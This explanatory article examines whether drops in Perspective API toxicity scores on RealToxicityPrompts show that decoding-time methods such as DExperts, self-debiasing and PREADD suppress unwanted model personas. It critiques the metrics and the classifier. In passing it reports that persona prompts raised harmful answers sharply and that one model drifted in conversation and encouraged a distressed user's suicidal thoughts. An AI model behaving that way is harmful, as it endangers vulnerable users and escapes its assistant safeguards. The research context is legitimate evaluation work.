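# Toxicity classifiers as evidence that decoding-time methods suppress unwanted personas

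## Personas, steering during generation, and toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores text by how likely people are to find it toxic, meaning rude, insulting or otherwise offensive. Publishers use these classifiers to sort reader comments. Researchers also use them to check whether a method has kept a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, from speaking as a hostile or otherwise unwanted character. Many of these methods work at decoding time, while the model is producing text, and don't change the model itself. The usual evidence that they work is a drop in the classifier's score. How much that drop shows depends on what it means for a model to speak as a character and on what the classifier was trained to measure.

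### How a language model picks its next word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a single character. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

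Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The final layer of the network does not produce probabilities directly. It produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software then picks a token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

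As a toy example of how much a logit matters, suppose the text so far is "My neighbour is so" and the only possible next tokens are "stupid" with a logit of 2, "kind" with 1 and "tall" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "stupid" changes these to 21%, 58% and 21%, so the most likely sentence is now a compliment. The model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, have not changed. The imagined speaker's attitude towards the neighbour may not have changed either, since the subtraction only made one word less likely.

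### Where a persona comes from

A persona is a consistent character in which a model speaks, with its own manner, attitudes and aims. Models acquire personas by learning to predict the next word of web text, which comes from many kinds of people. Predicting the next word of a text means predicting what its particular writer would put there. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained this way as able to play different characters "by predicting what that character might say".

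After this first round of training, a model is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it receives. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, fragments of legislative news and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. This further training, or post-training, teaches a model to speak as one character, the helpful assistant that chatbot users talk to.

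The model can still play other characters, and the simplest way to get one is to ask. A developer or user can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, that tells the model to be a lawyer, a pirate or an extremist. Lu and colleagues tried 1,100 pairings of a persona prompt with a harmful question on three models from 2024 and 2025 (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without a persona prompt.

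The opening text can also set a base model's persona without anyone assigning one. After the first half of an abusive forum post, the most likely continuation is more abuse in the same voice. Much of the research on toxicity scores relies on this effect, because its standard test, RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), is a 2020 set of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web for models to continue.

A persona can also shift over a long conversation without anyone intending it. Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, and used the tested models' internal activity to measure how far each one drifted from its assistant persona. The models stayed close to it when helping with coding and writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B ended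 up encouraging suicidal thoughts, a kind of harm that can occur without any rude language.

Leaving the assistant character is not bad in itself. The same researchers found that models gave more harmful answers when playing a demon than when playing an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the assistant. Calling a persona "unwanted" is therefore a judgement about the character and what it does. Persona suppression means making a model less likely to speak or act as that character.

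### Suppression during generation

One way to suppress a persona is to retrain the model. In post-training, developers train the model on curated conversations or reward responses that people prefer. This adjusts the model's weights, so the new behaviour is present wherever the model runs.

A decoding-time method intervenes at each step of generation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. This makes it attractive when the model is large and retraining is expensive, and it lets a developer turn the intervention up, down or off. However, the persona remains in the weights, so once the developer removes the intervention, the model can play every character it could before.

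These methods either combine logits or steer activations. Methods that combine logits adjust the model's scores for the next token using a second set of scores. This is similar to subtracting 2 from the score for "stupid" in the toy case above, except that the correction covers the whole vocabulary and changes at every step. Methods that steer activations change the intermediate numbers that the network computes before the logits. They add, subtract or limit a chosen direction in those numbers during generation.

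Methods in both families directly change the probabilities of the next token, but no one can tell from those probabilities alone whether a persona is gone. Someone has to examine the generated text. With 100,000 prompts and usually several continuations for each, most research groups couldn't pay people to read it all.

### How people's labels become a score

Wikipedia's editors had the same problem of scale years earlier. The site's English discussion pages held 63 million comments, too many for any team to check for personal attacks. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, had people label a small part of the comments and then trained a program to predict how they would label the rest. Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse, later developed its own classifier from that collaboration.

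The labelled part contained 115,737 comments. At least ten crowd-workers who had passed a short test judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. In a random sample, a majority of the workers judging each comment found an attack or harassment in only 0.9% of comments. A classifier cannot learn much from so few examples, so the researchers added comments that blocked users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. In that group the share was 16.9%.

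The workers often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, which was in line with similar studies. Wulczyn and colleagues trained some classifiers on only the majority verdict and others on the share of workers who saw an attack, so that a comment with seven votes out of ten was labeled 0.7. The classifiers trained on shares predict what fraction of people would see an attack, and they also predicted the majority verdict better than the classifiers trained on it.

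The classifiers relied on wording. The best one used short sequences of characters, which cope well with creative spellings of insults, and used no information about who was writing or what came before. It matched the pooled judgement of three crowd-workers, which makes it very useful for sorting 63 million comments. This also somewhat limits what its score can show, because the score stands in for a small panel of readers who often disagree and who judged comments rather than personas.

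### What Perspective measures

Jigsaw launched its classifier in 2017 as Perspective API, a free service that takes text from other programs and returns scores between 0 and 1. It became the usual way to measure toxicity in research on language models. The six attributes that reached full production are toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Toxicity is the main one, and most later research uses only that score.

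Jigsaw's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The crowd-workers who labelled the training data used a slightly different definition. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), a study based on interviews and the project's public documentation, reports that they were told a toxic comment was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". They rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the surrounding conversation.

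Under the published definition, a comment has to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away, whereas under the labelling instructions either is enough. Affectionate swearing between friends therefore counts as toxic under the instructions but not under the definition, and so does a polite comment so tedious that people leave. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, conclude that Perspective's model learned from labels that do not correspond to the definition its users see. The labels probably reflect rudeness more than the likelihood of people leaving, because a worker who sees one comment on its own can spot a swearword at once but has to guess whether anybody would have left the discussion.

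The score itself is also easy to overinterpret. Rieder and Skop explain that it indicates how likely a reader is to perceive a comment as toxic, not how severe the comment is. A mild insult that everyone recognises can therefore outscore a chilling remark that only some readers understand. Hartmann and colleagues go further and deny that the score matches any real share of readers, because Jigsaw normalised it against a dataset that was half toxic. The 0.9% from Wikipedia suggests that toxic comments are much rarer in real discussions. If a method lowers the average score from 0.6 to 0.3, the text has moved towards what the classifier treats as harmless, but this does not show that half as many people would object to it.

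Perspective's training data grew well beyond Wikipedia. Jigsaw's *Research* describes a dataset Jigsaw published of about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version trained on 38 million human-labeled records from the service's own live traffic, most of them in English. That version processes text as raw bytes instead of looking words up in a fixed vocabulary, which makes it harder to fool with misspellings and emoji. Its standard form has only about 102 million parameters, compared with 70 billion for a model like Llama 3.3 70B, because a moderation service has to respond quickly.

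### Why researchers adopted it

Perspective was popular largely because of its speed and price. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it was free, returned results in about 100 milliseconds and needed no preparation of the text, and Jigsaw raised its usage limits on request. It covered 18 languages. Jigsaw also published more about how it worked than most companies do about their own systems, and its association with Google, Wikimedia and the *New York Times* gave it credibility.

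Eventually, the main reason to use Perspective was that everyone else did. RTP relied on it, as did HELM, a widely used suite of tests for language models, so a team with a new method needed Perspective scores to compare its results with earlier ones. That is a sensible reason for any single team, but it doesn't show that the score is the right measure. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the service became the standard without being validated for that role. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

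Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of research papers, followed up citations, and found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61, about a quarter, used it to evaluate language models. Another 83 used it as a baseline for comparing other classifiers, 50 measured online discussion with it, 29 filtered training data with it, and 18 critiqued the tool itself. The true totals are probably higher, because the team could not obtain the full text of 57 papers. Unlike the comparisons and critiques, which examined Perspective itself, the 61 evaluations relied on it as a measuring tool, so anything it failed to detect is also missing from their published results.

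A newer alternative is the LLM judge, a large language model instructed to grade another model's output against a written standard. Lu and colleagues used one to decide which answers to their persona prompts were harmful, and it agreed with a human evaluator on 91.6% of 200 samples.

A judge of this kind can apply any standard given in its instructions, including one about character. Perspective scores a single passage by how a reader is likely to perceive it, while a persona is a pattern of manner, attitudes and aims that may run through many texts, some of them civil. If a decoding-time method lowers the score, it is therefore unclear what that shows about the persona.

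## How a model's toxicity score is computed

Perspective scores one piece of text at a time, but a claim that a method halves a model's toxicity needs a single number for the whole model. Most researchers compute that number with the procedure that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues published alongside their prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). The procedure involves a fair number of choices, several of which can change the result a lot.

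### Where the prompts come from

The prompts come from OpenWebText, a public collection of about 8 million English documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues split the documents into sentences, dropped any shorter than 64 characters or longer than 1,024, and scored the rest with Perspective. They then drew 25,000 sentences from each of four score bands: below 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 and above. They sampled the bands equally because only 2.1% of OpenWebText's documents scored 0.5 or more, so a random sample would have contained few toxic sentences.

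The researchers then split each sentence in half. They used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt and scored it on its own. After they removed non-English text, the set had 21,744 toxic prompts (those with a score of at least 0.5) and 77,272 non-toxic ones.

The label "non-toxic" is somewhat misleading. Half of the sampled sentences scored 0.5 or more as a whole, but only 22% of the prompts did, because the offensive part is usually in one half of the sentence. So more than a third of the non-toxic prompts are the openings of sentences that Perspective rated toxic. Gehman and colleagues found that the innocent-looking prompts that led every model they tested to produce toxic text often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". A model that continues one of these prompts with an insult may be predicting the original sentence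 quite accurately. The non-toxic prompts are therefore a harder test than random lines from the web.

### From continuations to three numbers

The model under test continues each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time. Gehman and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which picks each token at random from the smallest group of likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Perspective then scores each continuation without its prompt, which can hide the meaning of a sentence. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses", in which the last three words are harmless on their own but complete a toxic message.

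Researchers average the results over toxic and non-toxic prompts separately. They usually keep the prompt labels from 2020, although later versions of the classifier would label many prompts differently.

Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, with $N$ prompts and $K$ continuations of each. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over prompts:

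$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j} s_{ij}$$

Toxicity probability (TP) is the share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5:

$$\text{TP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_{j} s_{ij} > 0.5\right]$$

Toxic fraction (TF) is the share of all continuations above 0.5:

$$\text{TF} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left[s_{ij} > 0.5\right]$$

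Gehman and colleagues proposed expected maximum toxicity (EMT) and toxicity probability (TP). *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced the HELM test suite, which uses toxic fraction as its main toxicity metric.

The following invented scores, for four prompts with five continuations each, show how the three can differ.

| Prompt | Scores of the five continuations | Highest | Number above 0.5 |
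|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08, 0.12 | 0.62 | 1 |
| B | 0.20, 0.15, 0.30, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.90, 0.58 | 0.90 | 5 |
| D | 0.04, 0.46, 0.07, 0.11, 0.09 | 0.46 | 0 |

EMT is the average of the highest scores, (0.62 + 0.30 + 0.90 + 0.46) / 4 = 0.57. Two of the four prompts have a continuation above 0.5, so TP is 50%. Six of the 20 continuations are above 0.5, so TF is 30%.

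If a decoding-time method makes four of the five continuations of prompt C harmless but leaves the one scoring 0.90 unchanged, TF falls from 30% to 10%, while EMT and TP stay the same. If the method instead lowers the score of the third continuation of prompt A from 0.62 to 0.49, TP drops from 50% to 25%, although the text may be nearly as unpleasant as before.

### The effect of taking the worst of 25

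Toxicity probability sounds like the chance that a model will write something toxic. It is actually the chance that at least one of 25 attempts scores above 0.5, which is much higher. If each continuation independently has a chance $p$ of being flagged, all $K$ of them stay below the line with probability $(1-p)^K$, and so

$$\text{TP} = 1-(1-p)^K$$

| Chance $p$ per continuation | TP with 5 continuations | TP with 25 continuations |
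|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 12% |
| 3% | 14% | 53% |
| 10% | 41% | 93% |
| 20% | 67% | 99.6% |

If the classifier flags 3% of a model's continuations, the model thus gets a toxicity probability of 53%. Cutting the rate from 3% to 0.5% lowers the toxicity probability to 12%, a smaller proportional drop than the sixfold reduction in the rate. Halving the rate from 20% to 10% barely changes the toxicity probability, because almost every prompt still produces at least one flagged continuation.

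This helps explain why the original results looked so alarming. GPT-2 had an EMT of 0.51 and a TP of 48% on non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 88% on toxic ones. GPT-3, about 1,400 times larger, scored almost the same. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) repeated the GPT-2 test in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* with a single continuation for each non-toxic prompt, and only about 4.2% of the continuations reached 0.5. The comparison is rough because the classifier had changed in the meantime, but most of the gap between 4.2% and 48% comes from counting a prompt as a failure if even one of its 25 continuations reaches 0.5.

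The formula would turn 4.2% into 66%, well above the 48% that Gehman and colleagues measured. One likely reason is that some prompts are riskier than others. A model that always produced toxic text on 3% of prompts and never on the others would have both a toxic fraction and a toxicity probability of 3%. If the same toxic fraction were spread evenly over all prompts, the toxicity probability would be 53%. Toxicity probability therefore depends on how widely toxic continuations are spread across prompts as well as on how many there are.

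EMT also grows with the number of attempts. Gehman and colleagues had GPT-2 write 10,000 texts with no prompt and repeatedly drew random samples from them. The highest score averaged 0.44 in samples of 25 and 0.65 in samples of 100. *Aya Model* (2024), which reports toxicity tests of a multilingual model, warns that both metrics rise with $K$.

Results with different values of $K$ should therefore never appear in the same table, but they did from the start. Gehman and colleagues tested PPLM, a decoding-time method that uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations at each step. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so they drew only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. They reported a toxicity probability of 17% on non-toxic prompts, compared with 48% for GPT-2. If all prompts were equally likely to produce toxic continuations,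 17% with 10 continuations would correspond to 37% with 25. Since prompts differ, PPLM's figure for 25 continuations would probably be between 17% and 37%. PPLM may well have reduced toxicity, but some of the reported drop came from sampling fewer continuations.

### What a score of 0.7 means

All three metrics rely on Perspective's score being meaningful, and two of them depend on whether it passes 0.5. Researchers disagree about what the score means. Google calls it a "level of confidence in the attribute label" in its technical description of the service, but that phrase doesn't specify how often the confidence is justified.

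Gehman and colleagues read the score as a probability of toxicity, because Jigsaw had calibrated it with isotonic regression. This technique fits a rising curve to test data, so that if 70% of the comments with a certain raw output are toxic, that output becomes 0.7. Welbl and colleagues also describe the scores as calibrated probabilities. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a set of safety tests for language models, interprets 0.7 more concretely, to mean that seven out of ten human moderators would call the text toxic. This reading fits Jigsaw's training labels. According to *Google*, the software vendor ModsysML's notes on Jigsaw's documentation, each label was the share of raters who tagged a comment as toxic, as were some of the Wikipedia labels.

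Hartmann and colleagues reject all of these readings because of the half-toxic dataset that Jigsaw used to normalise the scores. The two sides are closer than they sound, since calibration always holds for a particular mix of texts. A score can be a correct probability for a half-toxic dataset and far too high for anything else. If toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in the calibration data, Bayes' rule gives the correction. For a score $s$ and a true share of toxic texts $\pi$,

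$$P(\text{toxic} \mid s) = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

With $\pi$ = 50% the formula returns the score itself, so 0.7 means a 70% probability. With $\pi$ = 2%, roughly the share of OpenWebText that Perspective rated toxic, a score of 0.7 means a probability of only 4.5%, and a text needs a score of 0.98 to have an even chance of being toxic. These figures are reliable only if the formula's assumption holds, and language models' output surely differs from the comments Jigsaw used.

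Comparisons between models can be valid despite this problem, since a higher score still indicates a text that is more likely to be toxic, but absolute rates are unreliable. The better a suppression method works, the smaller $\pi$ becomes, and the less likely it is that a remaining text with a high score is toxic. Welbl and colleagues saw this pattern when they had people read the output of heavily detoxified models.

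### Thresholds, cut-off words and other details

The usual threshold of 0.5 is lower than what moderators use. Welbl and colleagues give 0.7 to 0.9 as the advisable range for moderation, and ModsysML's notes recommend 0.7 or 0.9 for social scientists who study harassment. In the invented table, raising the threshold to 0.7 would halve TF from 30% to 15% and TP from 50% to 25%, while EMT, which has no threshold, would stay at 0.57. Hartmann and colleagues found that papers often don't report their threshold. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, noticed that the original benchmark's paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic but its code doesn't, though this should affect few texts.

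The 20-token limit matters more. A token can be part of a word, so a continuation may stop mid-word. "Assistant" can be cut to "ass", which Perspective may flag. Twenty tokens can also be too few to show what a sentence means. Welbl and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with continuations of up to 100 tokens and removed any unfinished sentence at the end. Using a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they compared PPLM with retraining on data that excluded every document above a certain Perspective score. The table gives the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts.

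| Version of the model | 20 tokens | Up to 100 tokens, whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 44% | 37% |
| PPLM | 25% | 22% |
| Training data filtered at 0.2 | 28% | 13% |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 17% | 4% |

Every intervention helps under both protocols, and Welbl and colleagues describe the overall results as similar, but the ranking changes. PPLM does slightly better than the milder data filter with 20 tokens and clearly worse with whole sentences. The two models stay the same, so the change comes from the length and ending of the texts. Since both of these changed at once, it's impossible to say how much of the shift came from the cut-off words.

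Pozzobon and colleagues list other ways HELM departs from the original protocol. HELM uses 1,000 prompts and draws 5 continuations for each instead of 25. By the formula above, a model with a 3% chance of toxicity per continuation would have a toxicity probability of 14% in HELM and 53% in the original protocol. HELM's default sampling settings can also make a model choose the most likely token every time, which produces five nearly identical continuations. In that case, HELM counts identical toxic texts once but still divides by five, so a model that gives the same insult five times has a toxic fraction of 20% for that prompt, instead of the 100% given by the plain formula.

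The two protocols also use different Perspective scores. Perspective can return a summary score for the whole text and span scores for parts of it, such as single sentences. Gehman and colleagues used the summary score, whereas HELM uses the first span score. The difference is probably small for a one-sentence continuation, but HELM may miss an insult that follows a polite sentence. Pozzobon and colleagues conclude that HELM's toxicity figures are not comparable with those from papers that follow the original protocol.

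Other teams have changed the procedure. *aiXamine* uses only the toxic prompts and reports the share of safe completions, so a higher number is better. *Whispering Experts* (2024), which tests a method that dampens individual neurons, keeps the 25 continuations of 20 tokens but samples each token from the 50 most likely ones. It also replaces Perspective with another classifier, because Jigsaw can change Perspective's model without notice. Each of these choices is defensible, but a toxicity probability of 20% in one paper and 30% in another may reflect only a difference in procedure.

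### How well Perspective matched its users' own judgement

Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective before relying on it. Three of them judged 100 documents from OpenWebText and 100 texts written by GPT-2, then compared their judgements with Perspective's scores. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the human-written documents, with a correlation of 0.83, but on 80% of GPT-2's texts, with a correlation of 0.65.

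With only 100 texts of each kind, the gap between 88% and 80% could be chance. The fall in correlation is harder to dismiss, and it is expected because Jigsaw trained Perspective on comments written by people. Gehman and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.97 on such comments, meaning that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 97% of the time. The check on GPT-2 is more relevant to later research, but it covers only the unmodified model, and a method that steers generation away from high scores produces a different kind of text. Later studies ran larger human evaluations.

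Agreement of 80% doesn't show whether the errors are misses or false alarms. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* gives a worked example of its metric in which the harmless continuation "son of an immigrant grocer" counts as toxic. False alarms matter much more when the score is taken from the worst of 25 continuations. If Perspective wrongly flagged one in 100 harmless continuations, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 22%.

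## Decoding-time methods and the reductions reported for them

Most of the methods researchers have tested with these scores contrast two sets of logits. At each step, the software computes the model's ordinary logits and a second set that favours the unwanted kind of text, then moves the ordinary logits away from the second set. The second set may come from a separate model trained on toxic comments or from the same model with a different prompt. This choice largely determines whether the method targets a kind of text or a kind of speaker.

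### DExperts: subtracting a model trained on toxic comments

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, steered one language model with the help of two others. The base model was GPT-2 Large. The expert had learned from harmless comments and the anti-expert from toxic ones. All three models read the text so far. If $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the probabilities for the next token are

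$$\tilde{P} = \text{softmax}\left(z + a\,(z^+ - z^-)\right)$$

The number $a$ sets the strength of the correction, and Liu and colleagues used 2. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies the base model's probability for each token by $(P^+/P^-)^a$ and then rescales the results to sum to one. Tokens become more probable if the expert gives them a higher probability than the anti-expert does, and less probable if it gives them a lower one.

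Suppose the text so far is again "My neighbour is so", and only "kind" or "stupid" can follow.

| | "kind" | "stupid" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's logit | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Expert's logit | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Anti-expert's logit | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Expert minus anti-expert | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Corrected logit, with $a$ = 2 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Probability before the correction | 38% | 62% |
| Probability after the correction | 99.6% | 0.4% |

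The gap between the two words in the fourth row is 3. A strength of 2 doubles it to 6, which multiplies the odds of "kind" by $e^6$, or about 400. So moderate disagreement between the two helper models can nearly rule out a word.

The correction also affects words that are harmless on their own. After "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the toxic model gives "her" a higher probability than "his", which leads towards violence against the woman. The formula lowers the probability of "her" in that position, whereas a list of banned words could hardly include it.

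To keep the text fluent, Liu and colleagues applied the correction only to the likely tokens that nucleus sampling keeps from the base model. This stops the helper models from introducing words that make no sense in context, but the method can't avoid toxic text if all of those tokens lead to it.

The researchers made both helper models by fine-tuning GPT-2 on comments published by Jigsaw. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic. Jigsaw also developed Perspective, so the labels and the Perspective scores have a common origin.

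The test used 10,000 non-toxic RTP prompts, with the usual 25 continuations for each. The last column of the table gives perplexity, which is lower when a larger model assigns the text a higher probability. Lower values suggest more fluent writing.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no intervention | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts only) | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 |
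| Expert writing alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| Further training on low-toxicity web text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| Anti-expert without an expert | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |

GeDi, an earlier decoding-time method, uses a small model to estimate how toxic each possible next token would make the text. DExperts produced less toxic and more fluent text than GeDi. If all prompts were equally risky, the toxicity probability of 12.8% for DExperts would mean that about 0.5% of individual continuations were toxic, compared with 2.9% for plain GPT-2, a roughly fivefold drop.

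PPLM did surprisingly badly, scoring almost the same as GPT-2 with no intervention when tested with 25 continuations per prompt. Gehman and colleagues had measured a toxicity probability of only 17% for PPLM with 10 continuations. The 25-continuation test also used a larger base model and a new classifier for PPLM, so the number of continuations probably explains only part of the difference.

The expert's own text was not much less toxic than GPT-2's, although the expert was trained only on comments that nobody had marked as toxic. It is useful mainly because its text resembles internet comments, as the anti-expert's does, so subtracting one from the other cancels their shared style and leaves mostly the toxicity. When Liu and colleagues replaced the expert with the base model, toxicity scores still fell substantially, but the text became less fluent and more repetitive.

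The method also takes little data and training time to adapt. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics processor were enough to match GeDi's toxicity. The helper models could also steer GPT-3 Ada, even though OpenAI offered it only through an online service that showed the 100 most likely tokens at each step. They reduced its toxicity probability from 51.5% to 11.1%.

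A developer with a few hundred posts by one type of speaker could presumably train an anti-expert on that speaker, but Liu and colleagues did not try this. Their anti-expert imitates many commenters who may have nothing in common except that annotators found their comments toxic, so DExperts as tested acts against a kind of text rather than a type of speaker.

### Self-debiasing: prompting for the unwanted text

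Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, did without helper models. At each step they ran the same model on the plain text and on the text with an introduction such as "The following text contains a threat". The introduction makes threatening words likelier, which reveals the words to avoid. For each possible next word $w$, let $p(w)$ be its ordinary probability and $p_{\text{bad}}(w)$ its probability after the introduction. The method computes the difference

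$$\Delta(w) = p(w) - p_{\text{bad}}(w)$$

and multiplies $p(w)$ by a scaling function before rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta \ge 0 \\ e^{\lambda \Delta} & \text{if } \Delta < 0 \end{cases}$$

The scaling function lowers a word's probability only if the introduction makes the word more likely. The constant $\lambda$ sets how steeply the penalty grows. Suppose the introduction raises a word's probability from 30% to 35%, so that $\Delta$ is −0.05. With $\lambda$ = 10 the method multiplies the word's probability by 0.61, and with $\lambda$ = 50 by 0.08. With $\lambda$ = 100 the factor would be 0.007, but Schick and colleagues set a minimum of 0.01.

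The penalty depends on the difference in probability, not the ratio, so it is mild for rare words. If the introduction makes a slur four times as likely, from 0.1% to 0.4%, even $\lambda$ = 100 removes only about a quarter of its probability. This mattered little in the experiments, which used beam search, because beam search looks for the most probable continuation and seldom reaches rare words. It could matter more when a model picks words at random.

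In the main experiment, Schick and colleagues used six introductions at once, with descriptions taken from Perspective's own attributes, including one for sexually explicit language. Each word received the penalty from whichever introduction made it most likely. The prompts were the 1,225 "challenging" ones in RTP, which lead many models to write highly toxic text. GPT-2 XL wrote one 20-token continuation for each, and Perspective gave 61.1% of these a toxicity score of at least 0.5. Self-debiasing lowered the share to 45.7% with $\lambda$ = 10, 34.7% with $\lambda$ = 50 and 29.5% with $\lambda$ = 100. The model became slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text, and its perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.4 at the strongest setting.

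Banning 403 words outright lowered the share of toxic continuations to 44.5%, about the same as self-debiasing at its mildest setting. Combining the two methods lowered it to 36.5%.

The method clearly fails on some prompts. One prompt quoted a police report in which a man swears at a mother, and GPT-2 XL continued it by repeating a death threat. With $\lambda$ = 10 it wrote the same continuation, and Perspective scored it at 0.95 both times. This is probably because the threat was already so likely that the introduction could hardly raise its probability, which left $\Delta$ close to zero.

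Self-debiasing also depends on the model's ability to recognise the unwanted text. When Schick and colleagues asked models whether a passage contained each attribute, GPT-2 XL's answers matched Perspective's labels 72.7% of the time on average, while the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. The descriptions all concern what a text contains rather than who is speaking, so self-debiasing, like DExperts, acts against a kind of text.

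### PREADD: the same contrast with logits

Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, also ran one model with and without an introduction, but they contrasted the logarithms of the probabilities. If $P$ is the ordinary probability of a token and $P_r$ its probability after the introduction, the new logit is

$$\log P + s\,(\log P_r - \log P)$$

A strength $s$ of 1 gives ordinary prompting. A larger value exaggerates the effect of the introduction, and a negative value reverses it. Pei and colleagues used −1, which makes the new probability proportional to $P^2/P_r$. This is the same as DExperts with a strength of 1, no expert, and the prompted model as the anti-expert. If the introduction makes a slur four times as likely, the slur's probability falls to a quarter of its original value before rescaling, however rare the slur was.

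The introduction described the text to follow as one that "perpetuates negative stereotypes, is threatening or sexually explicit, or contains profane language". A second version of PREADD instead used the most similar sentence from a collection of 1,000 highly toxic ones. Pei and colleagues generated 32-token continuations with OPT-6.7B, a base model, and reported their average Perspective score.

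| Method | 1,000 random RTP prompts | 1,000 most toxic RTP prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.152 | 0.375 |
| Introduction asking for non-toxic text | 0.200 | 0.441 |
| FUDGE | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| PREADD, fixed introduction | 0.134 | 0.299 |
| PREADD, similar toxic sentence | 0.122 | 0.326 |

FUDGE adjusts the logits with a small classifier, which in this test was trained on RTP's own toxicity scores. On the most toxic prompts, PREADD with the fixed introduction did best, cutting average toxicity by about 20%. On random prompts, it cut average toxicity by about 12% and did slightly worse than FUDGE.

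Prompting for non-toxic text made the output more toxic. Schick and colleagues had anticipated this, because language models of that time often handled negation poorly and people rarely say that a text is not racist unless it concerns racism. A base model given such a statement is therefore likely to produce text about racism. For this reason, both teams prompted for the unwanted text and then steered the output away from it.

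In one published example of a successful correction, the prompt is an expletive-filled complaint about a jacket and everyone who bought it. OPT-6.7B continues with more swearing, while the version with PREADD turns to the jacket's price on resale sites. It keeps the prompt's slang and casual spelling, so the speaker could easily be the same person in a better mood. PREADD reduced the abuse by changing the subject, and it is hard to tell from 32 tokens whether the speaker's attitude changed.

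The headline figures for these three methods aren't comparable, because the models, prompts, sampling and metrics all differed. Toxicity probability fell by 75% with DExperts, the share of toxic continuations fell by 52% with self-debiasing, and the average toxicity score fell by 20% with PREADD.

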